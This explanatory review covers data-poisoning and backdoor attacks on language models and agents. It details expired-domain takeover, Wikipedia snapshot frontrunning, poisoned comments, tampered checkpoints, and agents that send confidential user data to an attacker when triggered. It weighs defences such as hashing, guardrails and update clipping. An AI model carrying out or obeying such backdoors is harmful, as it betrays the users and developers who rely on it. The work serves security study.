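Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the poisoning. On the 300 command-line tasks, the poisoned four-billion-parameter models got the first word of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. They matched the whole reference command 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%. Exact matching understates their ability because different commands can do the same job, but the models are still weak agents. The attack test checked only whether the attack command appeared in the model's output. A language model reviewed a sample and judged that almost all of the commands would have run as written.

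### Medical misinformation and security alerts

An attacker who wants to spread false information doesn't need a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber et al., 2025) tested this with medical misinformation. According to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which a language model could write for five dollars, and led to 4.8% more harmful content. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the team's medical centre, says that the most popular open benchmarks could not detect the poisoned models.

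The medical study used a million poisoned tokens in 100 billion, the lowest dose that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues. That dose produced a strong backdoor in their experiment but only a modest change in the medical study. One likely reason is that a normal corpus contains much genuine text about vaccines and almost nothing about a meaningless trigger. The supplement to the medical study reports how often the attacked topics and a set of control topics appear in The Pile, a large public training corpus. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. An attacker might therefore do more damage with the same number of articles about an obscure drug.

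Alber and colleagues also built a defence that checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It compares medical claims with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between things such as drugs and diseases. The screen caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about a fifth of what it flagged was harmless. It can work without knowing how the misinformation got into the model, and it may also catch ordinary mistakes.

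Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, simulated someone who publishes a model for sorting security alerts that has been fine-tuned to dismiss every alert about one particular user. They built a synthetic set of 1,000 alerts, 850 benign and 150 malicious, and added 100 malicious alerts about the target user, labeled "benign". They kept another 100 such alerts for testing.

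| Version | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama: target's malicious alerts dismissed | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen: target's malicious alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that a team could mistake the poisoned model for an improvement, because its accuracy is about 4.5 times that of the original. But the original was a very poor classifier. Labeling every alert benign would have given 85% accuracy on the original dataset, and would also have dismissed every alert about the target.

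The poisoned models may have learned only to call every alert benign. Both scored 82.7% accuracy, and the untuned Qwen model scored 17.3%, so the two figures add up to exactly 100%. One would expect this if the untuned model called every alert malicious and both poisoned models called every alert benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen do not report how the poisoned models treated malicious alerts about other users, which would settle the question. If the models called those benign too, the poison broke the classifier instead of planting a backdoor, and a team could discover this by testing a handful of known attacks.

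The clean Qwen model already dismissed 71% of the target's malicious alerts. Subtracting this baseline leaves at most 29 of the 100 percentage points attributable to the poison.

### Why 250 documents is not a universal threshold

The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, immediately after pretraining, with one kind of document. Hu and colleagues also tried small numbers of documents and got very different results. The table compares these with the results of the gibberish experiments, using the any-of-32 rate for the agents.

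| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Tested after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 100 | 168,000 | Pretraining | Failed |
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 250 | 420,000 | Pretraining | Worked at every size |
| Gibberish, Zhang and colleagues | Not fixed | 1 million | Post-training | Worked |
| Agent, 4 billion parameters, ordinary text | 250 | 50,000 | Post-training | 0.0% |
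| Agent, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 2,500 | 500,000 | Post-training | 1.4% |
| Agent, 4 billion parameters, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | Post-training | 0.8% |
| Agent, 1.7 billion parameters, rare string | 50,000 | 10 million | Post-training | 20.8% |

With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command in any of five runs, which covered both triggers and all three sizes. The test differed from the gibberish experiment in three ways, so this isn't a failed replication. The documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poison. The behaviour was more complicated, and the test came after a full course of post-training. Any of these differences could explain why the agents never issued the command. Document length can't be the only reason, though, because 2,500 of the shorter documents contained more poisoned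 tokens than the 250 gibberish documents and still had almost no effect.

Each of these low-dose agent runs used a single seed, and the results are erratic. In the four-billion-parameter model, twenty times as many poisoned documents produced a lower rate, which must be mostly noise. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens, more than double its best result in the main experiment, where it trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. The shorter training may have left the backdoor less time to fade, or the seed may have been lucky. Either way, these runs can't establish a threshold for agents.

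To get a number for a particular system, a developer would have to specify the behaviour, the form of the poison, the learning rate, the later training and the success rate that counts as dangerous. Souly and colleagues' broader finding is more useful than the number itself. Adding clean data gave little or no protection in their tests, so a developer shouldn't count on a large corpus to dilute a small amount of poison.

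### How far the results have been repeated, and what remains untested

The gibberish backdoor has the best support. Zhang and colleagues planted it in models of five sizes, and Souly and colleagues reproduced it in larger models with more data. The finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share also held for a second behaviour in Pythia and for fine-tuning in two other models. However, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando co-wrote all three pretraining studies, so these are not independent checks.

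The results for harmful compliance are more mixed. Souly and colleagues produced it reliably by poisoning the fine-tuning data, while Zhang and colleagues could not make it last when they poisoned only the pretraining data. In the agent experiments, a harmful behaviour planted in pretraining did last, but it was a single fixed command, which a model can memorise. Hu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could make more flexible behaviour equally durable, such as commands that adapt to the victim's system or subtle flaws in the code that an agent writes.

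None of these experiments comes close to the scale of a frontier model. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, about a fortieth of the 11 trillion that a model with 520 billion parameters may require. Hu and colleagues reasonably expect the danger to be at least as great at that scale, because their attack became more successful with every increase in model size, but they tested only three sizes, the largest with four billion parameters. Many developers now also train the model on more high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and these studies don't show whether backdoors would survive that stage. All the experimenters put the poison straight into the training data, bypassing crawling and filtering.

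Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test poisoning at full scale by planting harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several doses, and checking which ones still work at the end of the training pipeline. Few outsiders could afford this test, but it would add little cost for a developer who is already going to pretrain the model.

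## Measurements of whether planted content reaches the training set

Nearly all the experiments so far bypassed the crawlers and filters that a real attacker's poison must get through to reach the training set. When Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues wrote *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), they knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset, despite hundreds of papers on the effects of poisoned training data. They suggest that researchers had ignored how the poison would get into a dataset. Their study, revised in 2024, and two from 2026 try to measure whether planted content reaches the training set.

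### Buying pages that a dataset already lists

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would take up hundreds of terabytes and copyright or privacy rules may forbid sharing them. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list, and some pages may have changed since then. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this. In the simplest version, the attacker waits until a website's owner stops paying for the domain name, buys it, and puts new images at the old addresses. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the list.

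To measure how much of ten such datasets was for sale, the researchers looked up every listed domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record, and as buyable if a registrar was also offering it. They then ranked the buyable domains by the number of images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets of image addresses. That is about 41,000 images in the first and 75,000 in the second.

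Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

An attacker also needs victims who still download the images. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset and logged requests to them for a year. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, so nobody received altered data, and offered to return the domains to their former owners. Because ordinary crawlers also visited, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains and if those addresses made up at least half of its requests to the domains. By this strict rule, they recorded over 800 downloads that an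 attacker could have poisoned.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" tested the effect of replacing images in a private copy of LAION-400M. For each of 20 target images, it replaced 1,000 listed images (0.00025% of the dataset) with the target, choosing places where the existing caption already suited the attack. One model trained on the altered dataset misclassified six of ten targets as intended, and a safety filter that relies on the same type of model flagged nine of ten harmless pictures as indecent. The attack therefore requires no control over captions and far less than 0.01% of the data.

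Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out such an attack by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found a single match in one dataset, a speculator serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, where roughly 180 million images had changed, they inspected a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. An attack on a handful of domains could have escaped this search.

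### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely end up in a training set. But developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule, rather than on the live site. A snapshot keeps any edit present when the article was copied, even if an editor reverts it a minute later. An attacker can therefore make the edit shortly before the article is copied, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

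The timing is easy to predict because the copying programs work through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace. If the current snapshot starts at time *s*, and the previous one started at *s′* and reached the article at *t′*, then the new copying time is

*t* ≈ *s* + (*t′* − *s′*).

If the last snapshot reached an article five hours after starting, the next one will reach it after about five hours. Predictions of this time were usually right to within about half an hour.

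The researchers used 18 months of Wikipedia's public edit history to estimate how long malicious edits last, and made no edits themselves. About 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. An attacker has to edit early enough to be included in the snapshot, but late enough that editors don't have time to react. With the best timing, and with cautious assumptions about both risks, 6.5% of malicious edits would have ended up in the snapshot.

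The 6.5% figure is more useful as the probability that a malicious edit reaches the training set than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. Rate limits and bans would stop an attacker long before they poisoned that much of the site. At 6.5% per edit, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits to get poison into 250 articles, which is still a lot to make unnoticed.

### What the two defences cost

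A maintainer can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The downloader then discards every image that doesn't match its hash. This stops the attack completely if the maintainer computed the hash before the attacker took over the page.

Checking images against their original hashes also discards many harmless ones. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of CC-3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The other 1.8 million had changed, most of them probably through resizing or re-encoding. A developer using the check would therefore have lost 62% of the images still available. A looser, "perceptual" hash tolerates resizing, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image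 that matches it.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes, including CC-3M and LAION-400M. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But LAION-400M's maintainers left the hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Optional checks may achieve little. Two older face datasets already came with hashes, and of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no hashes.

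Wikipedia could counter frontrunning by copying its articles in random order. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so if the copying lasts 24 hours, an edit made at a random time has about a one-in-ten chance of being live when its article is copied. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any reversals that trusted editors make in the meantime. A day's wait would catch 90% of vandalism before release, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. This would make the data slightly older and take some extra work. Neither measure does much for articles that few people watch. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

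Neither defence works for ordinary web pages, which make up most of a language model's training text. These pages usually have no trusted earlier version to compare against, and no community of editors checks the whole web.

### From a comment box to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who buys no domains and simply posts comments on other people's pages with an automated tool. Their HALFLIFE analysis splits the inclusion probability into three factors:

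*P*(included) = *P*(the page takes comments) × *P*(text extraction keeps the comment) × *P*(the page passes the filters).

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the web text in open training sets, and detected comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced real comments in the archived pages with their own, short question-and-answer pairs of 37.5 words on average. They then ran a common tool that strips a page down to its main text, and 71.9% of the planted comments survived. For the third, they applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. These consist of simple rules about length, repetition and symbols, then a check for English, then a classifier that scores quality. Together they let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%. The full product is

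0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned pages were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the final corpus, the attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013).

| Stage | Share that gets through | Left of 190,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The page takes comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
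| Simple rules | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| English check | 40.4% | 540 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

(The introduction to the paper gives 0.15% instead of 0.13%, without explaining the difference. That would lower the number of attempts to about 167,000.)

Most of these attempts are visits to pages with nowhere to comment. The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, which an automated tool could easily do. However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 84,429 (23%) allowed posting without an account. An attacker who didn't register anywhere would need more than 800,000 attempts.

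Comments are also much shorter than the documents Souly and colleagues used, which averaged 1,680 tokens. A comment of 37.5 words is roughly 50 tokens, so 250 comments contain about a thirtieth as much text as 250 of those documents. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final corpus, which would take more than six million attempts. Nobody has tested whether 250 texts as short as a comment can plant a backdoor.

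Graf and colleagues had a language model revise the comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but survival did not rise significantly. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%. This is probably because the filters score the page as a whole and one short comment hardly changes the score. The choice of page should therefore matter much more than the wording of the comment. Since the filters are public, an attacker could look for pages that already pass them, and the 0.13% estimate would then be too low.

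In other respects the estimate is probably too high. Graf and colleagues posted no comments on real websites, to avoid harming anyone. They tested automated comments on their own copy of WordPress, the most common platform, and found that the comments appeared in the page and survived text extraction. But a real site may have spam filters or moderators that don't show up in an archived page. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the crawler returns after a comment is posted, because all the sampled pages had already been crawled.

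### Advertisements and rewriting

An attacker can pay an advertising network to place text on thousands of other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this text never reaches the corpus. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty containers and none held a text advertisement. The networks fill the slots only when a browser runs the page's scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't do.

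The researchers then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate embedded page, whose contents a crawler can't read from the main page. About 5.6% contained readable text, all of it either automatic links from Google or stray program code. The study covered automatically placed advertisements but not sponsored articles, which the site's owner publishes as ordinary text.

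Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it. To test how this affects poisoned content, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in about 300 documents each and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph.

| Planted content | Still present after rewriting |
|---|---|
| Trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% |
| Trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
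| Trigger of an attack that unlocks harmful answers | 6.7% |
| Claim that one product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all copies of the gibberish backdoor. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, the attacker would need about 15 million comment attempts for 250 copies to survive. In the third attack, the harmful answers survived in 70% of documents but usually without their trigger, so they no longer formed a backdoor. Claims in fluent prose mostly survived because the rewriting model is supposed to preserve meaning. Rewriting would probably also preserve many of the prose documents in Hu and colleagues' agent experiment, although nobody has tested that.

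### Whether planted preferences last

Graf and colleagues therefore concentrated on claims, and tested whether comments promoting a product affect models trained on them. They pretrained models of five sizes on Dolma 3 web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and added comments that favoured one member of a pair such as Boeing and Airbus. They then used clean examples to train each model as an assistant. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without the comments scored between 51% and 57%. The table shows how many percentage points the comments added to this score, averaged over three pairs.

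| Parameters | Pretrained, 0.001% poison | Pretrained, 0.1% poison | Post-trained, 0.001% poison | Post-trained, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

With 0.1% poison, the pretrained models shifted by about 20 points, whatever their size. After post-training, the smallest model kept about 40% of this shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. In the largest model, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference after post-training, so the remaining two or three points may be mostly noise. These figures come from comments formatted as user–assistant conversations. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, which makes the text look more like a real comment, the effect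 in the two largest models fell to 0.1 and −0.3 points.

An attacker who posts comments would struggle to reach even the lowest dose, 0.001% of training tokens. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that dose is 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. If each comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to post nearly eight million comments to shift the finished assistant by two points.

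### Why the agent backdoor grew with size

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, larger models were instead more likely to keep the backdoor through post-training. The two studies differ in too many ways for their results to contradict each other.

| | Comments (Graf and colleagues) | Agents (Hu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million to 1.3 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion |
| Training tokens | 2.6 to 52 billion, rising with size | 100 billion at every size |
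| Poisoned tokens at 0.1% | 2.6 to 52 million | 100 million at every size |
| Planted behaviour | General preference, no trigger | Fixed command after a trigger |
| Poison | 40 short handwritten texts per experiment, repeated | Prose on thousands of topics in 50 styles |
| Clean post-training | Fine-tuning on chat and safety | Fine-tuning, preference training, reinforcement learning on command-line tasks |
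| Measure | Which of two given sentences is more probable | Whether the model writes the command |

Differences in the amount of poison and in model size can't explain much of the contrast between these results. The larger models in the comment experiment received more poison than the smaller ones but kept less of its effect, so a shortage of poison isn't the reason. The size ranges also overlap. The agents' backdoor was already growing stronger between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, while the preference had almost vanished by 709 million. Large models also don't always forget preferences, since Zhang, Rando and colleagues still found planted preferences after post-training in models with up to seven billion parameters.

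The kind of behaviour planted is a more likely explanation. As with the vaccine misinformation, clean text can counteract a planted preference, but none of it contradicts the link between the agents' trigger and the command. The preference also has no trigger, so any change in how the model answers questions can affect it.

The poison also varied much less in the comment experiment. At the highest dose, each of the 40 texts must have appeared roughly 26,000 times in the largest model's training data. A large model may simply memorise such texts, and this may have little effect once it answers in a different format. Hu and colleagues' agents seem to have learned something more general. After the first stage of post-training, the largest model issued the command about equally often for triggers that had appeared in the poison (92.2%) and for new ones of the same kind (92.0%).

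Post-training may have helped the agents' backdoor and weakened the behaviour planted in the comment experiment. Half of the agents' main fine-tuning examples involved command-line work, so the agents learned the skill that the backdoor requires. In the comment experiment, fine-tuning moved the model away from the format of the poison. However, Graf and colleagues tested each pretrained model in the same format as its poison and each finished assistant in the assistant's own format, so part of the apparent fading could come from the change of test.

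Separating these explanations would require planting both behaviours in the same models, with equally varied prose and the same post-training. Until then, a developer can't infer from the comment experiment that larger models are safer, or from the agent experiment that every kind of planted behaviour gets stronger with size.

### Planted text that crawlers have already collected

Opponents of AI are already running tools that feed useless or false text to crawlers. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, and Poison Fountain serves text and code with deliberate errors. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced content planted by such tools rather than planting their own. They used Reddit posts to identify eight addresses where the tools were running, then searched Common Crawl for the tools' output.

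Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the eight addresses. It stored nothing from the other five. The reasons included a block on AI crawlers and, as with the advertisements, content that appears only in a browser. The tools' developers ran all three addresses that were stored, and the one independent Poison Fountain site in the sample never appeared in the archive, so these results are weak evidence about what ordinary supporters of such tools can achieve.

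The researchers searched two earlier crawls in FineWeb, a released training corpus built from Common Crawl. Common Crawl had archived 36 pages from the Nepenthes maze in those crawls, and one of them was in FineWeb. When the researchers ran archived maze pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% passed, which predicts about one page in 36. This agreement suggests that rerunning a public pipeline gives realistic survival rates, though a single page is weak evidence.

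Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also show how much survival rates depend on the choice of pipeline, and Graf and colleagues used only one. The same Poison Fountain text survived at rates of 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% in three public pipelines. Ordinary Common Crawl pages, which are a better comparison for pages with comments, survived at 0.2%, 8.7% and 15.3%. If these ordinary-page rates replaced the 5.5% in the calculation above, the attacker would need between 67,000 and about five million attempts to place 250 comments.

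None of these pipelines screens for poison. Documents carrying three published poisoning attacks passed the same filters at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean versions. The filters test a page's form. Someone who controls the whole page can adjust that form, but a commenter can't change the rest of the page. When the researchers rebuilt one of the mazes without the punctuation at the ends of its paragraphs, the share of pages that passed FineWeb's filters fell from 91.9% to 16.4%.

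Attackers may find it easier to reach models in smaller languages. Carlini and colleagues examined 35 non-English editions of Wikipedia and found 22 easier to frontrun than the English one, with estimates of up to 25.3%. In a small language, even one organised publisher can supply much of the available text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of FineWeb's Uyghur text. Publishing news openly isn't poisoning in the sense used here, but a determined publisher could reach a similar share. Graf and colleagues' 0.13% doesn't cover smaller languages, because their filters discard any page that isn't in English.

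All these measurements also rely on public archives and filters. The large AI companies run their own crawlers and don't disclose what they collect or discard. Some may execute a page's scripts, visit sites more often than Common Crawl does, or remove all comments. Outsiders can't tell whether the inclusion probability for such a company is closer to 1% or to zero, but the company could measure it by running the same analysis on its own pipeline.

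## Simulated tampering with models, updates and training infrastructure

An attacker who supplies a ready-made model, takes part in federated learning or has stolen a password for the training platform can tamper with training or the model without getting anything past crawlers and filters. Experimenters who simulate these attackers give them more access and test different controls.

| Route | Access assumed | Simulated attack | Control tested |
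|---|---|---|---|
| Imported model | Everything up to the model's release | A developer fine-tunes a backdoored model on clean data | Further training, screening, monitoring |
| Federated update | A share of the participants | Some participants send harmful updates | The server's rule for combining updates |
| Training platform | One stolen password or access token | An intruder replaces a model file or edits training code | Permissions, signatures, logs |

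### Clean fine-tuning of a backdoored model

To simulate a tampered download, the experimenter plays both attacker and developer. As the attacker, the experimenter plants a backdoor in a model and saves its parameters in a file called a checkpoint. As the developer, the experimenter fine-tunes that checkpoint on clean data, then tests whether the trigger still works.

In an early public demonstration, PoisonGPT (2023), the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to give a false answer to a factual question, then uploaded it to a public repository under a name that resembled the original developer's. This illustrated how a developer might download a tampered model. Later experimenters have studied what happens when a developer trains such a model further.

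Whether a backdoor survives depends on how the clean examples pull on it. Let *L_b* be a loss that is low when the model obeys the trigger, and let *g_b* be its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. Let *g_c* be the gradient of the loss on the clean data. A small training step of size *η* moves the parameters by −*η g_c*, so *L_b* changes by about

−*η* (*g_b* · *g_c*).

If the clean data contain nothing like the trigger, this product may be close to zero, and the backdoor stays. If the clean data contradict the planted behaviour, as in Souly and colleagues' German questions with English answers, the product is negative and the backdoor fades. An attacker wants a positive product, because the victim's training would then strengthen the backdoor.

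Some researchers have designed attacks to achieve this. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) presents a method for choosing trigger words that align the two gradients. To test it, the researchers fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data from the task they had poisoned, and then on programming and maths problems, since an attacker can't know what users will train on. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to make an existing backdoor in a software-engineering agent more durable without changing its trigger. A test with an ordinary backdoor therefore gives only a lower bound on how durable a determined publisher could make one.

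A backdoor can remain dangerous even after fine-tuning weakens it. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input, and the backdoored model leaks its private instructions in response. After clean fine-tuning on an unrelated task, news classification, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy on that task did not reveal the backdoor, since it classified 91.55% of the news items correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean checkpoint.

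### Three ways to poison an agent

Developers often train agents on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, simulated three attackers who want an agent to send confidential user information to their server whenever a trigger appears:

- a data supplier who slips poisoned traces into the fine-tuning data;
- a publisher who releases a backdoored base model;
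- someone who controls only a web page or tool that the developer's agent uses while collecting traces.

In the third attack, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in a web page without directly altering the dataset. A large "teacher" agent follows the instructions, and the developer records the teacher's behavior and trains a smaller "student" agent on the recordings.

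They used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent uses software tools to serve customers of a simulated shop or airline, and in WebArena it carries out tasks on websites. The last row of the table below is for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other rows are for seven-billion-parameter Qwen models.

| Attack | Tasks | Share of poison | Attack success | Task success | Task success before any fine-tuning |
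|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | Shop | 5% | 99.7% | 35.4% | 22.6% |
| Poisoned traces | Web | 25% | 100% | 17.0% | 0.6% |
| Tampered base model, then 1,000 clean examples | Airline | 50% | 100% | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Poisoned environment | Shop | 5% | 100% | 43.8% | 22.6% |
| Poisoned environment | Web | 2.3% | 91.7% | 16.3% | 0.6% |

The attack succeeded with small amounts of poisoned data. With about 4,000 shop traces, 40 poisoned traces had no effect and 80 produced a success rate of 1%, but 100 produced 97%. On the web tasks, with about 45,000 examples, the attack first had some effect at 225 poisoned examples and succeeded 99.1% of the time at 454. A developer who stopped testing at 80 poisoned shop traces would have badly underestimated the danger.

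Boisvert and colleagues say that poisoned agents do their ordinary tasks as well as cleanly trained ones, but the results in their appendix suggest that they do slightly worse. On the shop tasks, the clean seven-billion-parameter agent succeeded 41.7% of the time, while the three trained on poisoned traces succeeded 35.4%, 36.5% and 39.1% of the time. All three poisoned versions of a smaller agent also did worse than its clean counterpart. These gaps could be due to chance. The margins of error for the shop results match what sampling 345 task attempts would produce, so they don't cover differences between training runs. But a developer with no clean agent for comparison would see only that the poisoned agent improved on the original model's 22.6%.

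The wording of the trigger also mattered. With 5% poison in the web data, a 100-token trigger in fluent prose worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with backdoors planted in pretraining, but they also used different requests for the two kinds of trigger. This experiment used the same tasks for both, which makes it more likely that the trigger itself caused the gap.

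Larger models were no better protected. With 5% of the shop traces poisoned, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. A different malicious action, sending the agent to the attacker's website, worked 69% of the time but cut task success to 5%, a drop a developer would notice.

### How well the agents' backdoors survived

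To simulate a tampered base model, Boisvert and colleagues first planted a backdoor by poisoning 50% of the training data for the tool tasks and 25% for the web tasks. Such high rates are reasonable for a publisher, who controls the whole training set. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on clean data. Attack success stayed above 90% on the tool tasks and at 100% on the web tasks.

The web result is the stronger evidence. The clean data there came from the previously poisoned collection, with the poison removed. On the tool tasks, the full clean fine-tuning used a tenth of the learning rate that had planted the backdoor, and two passes through the data instead of five. Such gentle training could be expected to leave a backdoor in place. A method that trains only a small add-on to the model used the original learning rate and also left the attack's success rate at 100%, but it changes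 far fewer parameters.

Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Training the shop agent with 5% poison on three passes through 200 clean tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but left attack success at 99.6%. The agent was rewarded for completing tasks and never encountered the trigger, so training did not discourage the planted behaviour. The pretraining backdoors of Hu and colleagues also survived clean reinforcement learning.

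In environment poisoning, the trigger at test time is the same hidden instruction that worked on the teacher, so the student may just be responding to an ordinary prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues tested the instruction without poisoned training, and it worked 17% of the time on the shop tasks and 41% on the web tasks. Poisoned training raised these rates by 83 and about 51 percentage points. The right baseline is a student fine-tuned on clean traces, but it isn't clear whether they used one. An untuned web agent completes almost no tasks, so it may also be bad at carrying out an attacker's instructions.

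### Defences tried on the agents

To screen the traces before training, Boisvert and colleagues ran them through four guardrail models, language models that flag harmful content. On directly poisoned shop traces, the most sensitive one caught 7.8% of the poisoned examples. It also flagged 51.8% of the clean ones, because they contained customers' addresses and card numbers. The others caught less than 5% of the poisoned examples.

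One guardrail did much better on the web traces from the poisoned environment, catching 69.3% with no false alarms, presumably because those traces contain the attacker's instructions in full. About 380 of the 1,242 poisoned traces would have remained. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this is still enough for the attack, since 225 examples had an effect in their experiment with direct poisoning. But 225 was the lowest number with any effect, the trigger was different, and they did not retrain an agent on the filtered data.

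Guardrails that monitored the agent as it ran had little effect, at best lowering attack success on the web tasks after environment poisoning from 91.7% to 84.6%. Another defence also monitors the agent as it runs, unlike scanners that inspect a model before use. It looks for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning has changed the model's parameters. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless airline tasks and all harmless web tasks.

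These tests did not include a simpler control, which is to let the agent contact only servers on an approved list. This would stop it from sending data to the attacker's server. Boisvert and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead plant another action, such as deleting data or changing permissions. Still, the developer would limit the damage without having to detect the backdoor.

### How one client's update enters the average

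In each round of federated learning, the server sends the current parameters *θ* to *n* clients. If client *k* ends its local training with *θ_k*, it returns the update Δ_*k* = *θ_k* − *θ*. In the simplest case the server takes the average and moves the shared model by it:

*θ*_new = *θ* + *η* × (Δ₁ + … + Δ_*n*)/*n*.

Suppose the model has only two parameters, *η* is 1, and nine of ten clients send the update (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1. The tenth client is malicious and sends (−60, −80), whose length is 100. A server that uses norm-bounding, also called clipping, scales every update longer than a threshold *τ* down to length *τ*. With *τ* = 1, the malicious update shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

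| Tenth client | What enters the average | Resulting change to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Malicious, no clipping | (−60, −80) | (−5.46, −7.28) |
| Malicious, with clipping | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.48, 0.64) |

When one client in ten is malicious, clipping the updates keeps the model moving in the right direction, with steps 80% of the normal size. Without clipping, the malicious updates push the model a long way in the wrong direction.

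Clipping limits an update's length but not its direction. Suppose the model has a third parameter that the honest clients have no reason to change, and the backdoor depends on it. The malicious client sends (0, 0, 1), which clipping leaves unchanged because it is no longer than the honest updates. Each such update raises the third parameter by 0.1, and the honest clients' updates don't lower it again. Real models are far more complicated, but the example shows why a defence against general damage may do less against a backdoor.

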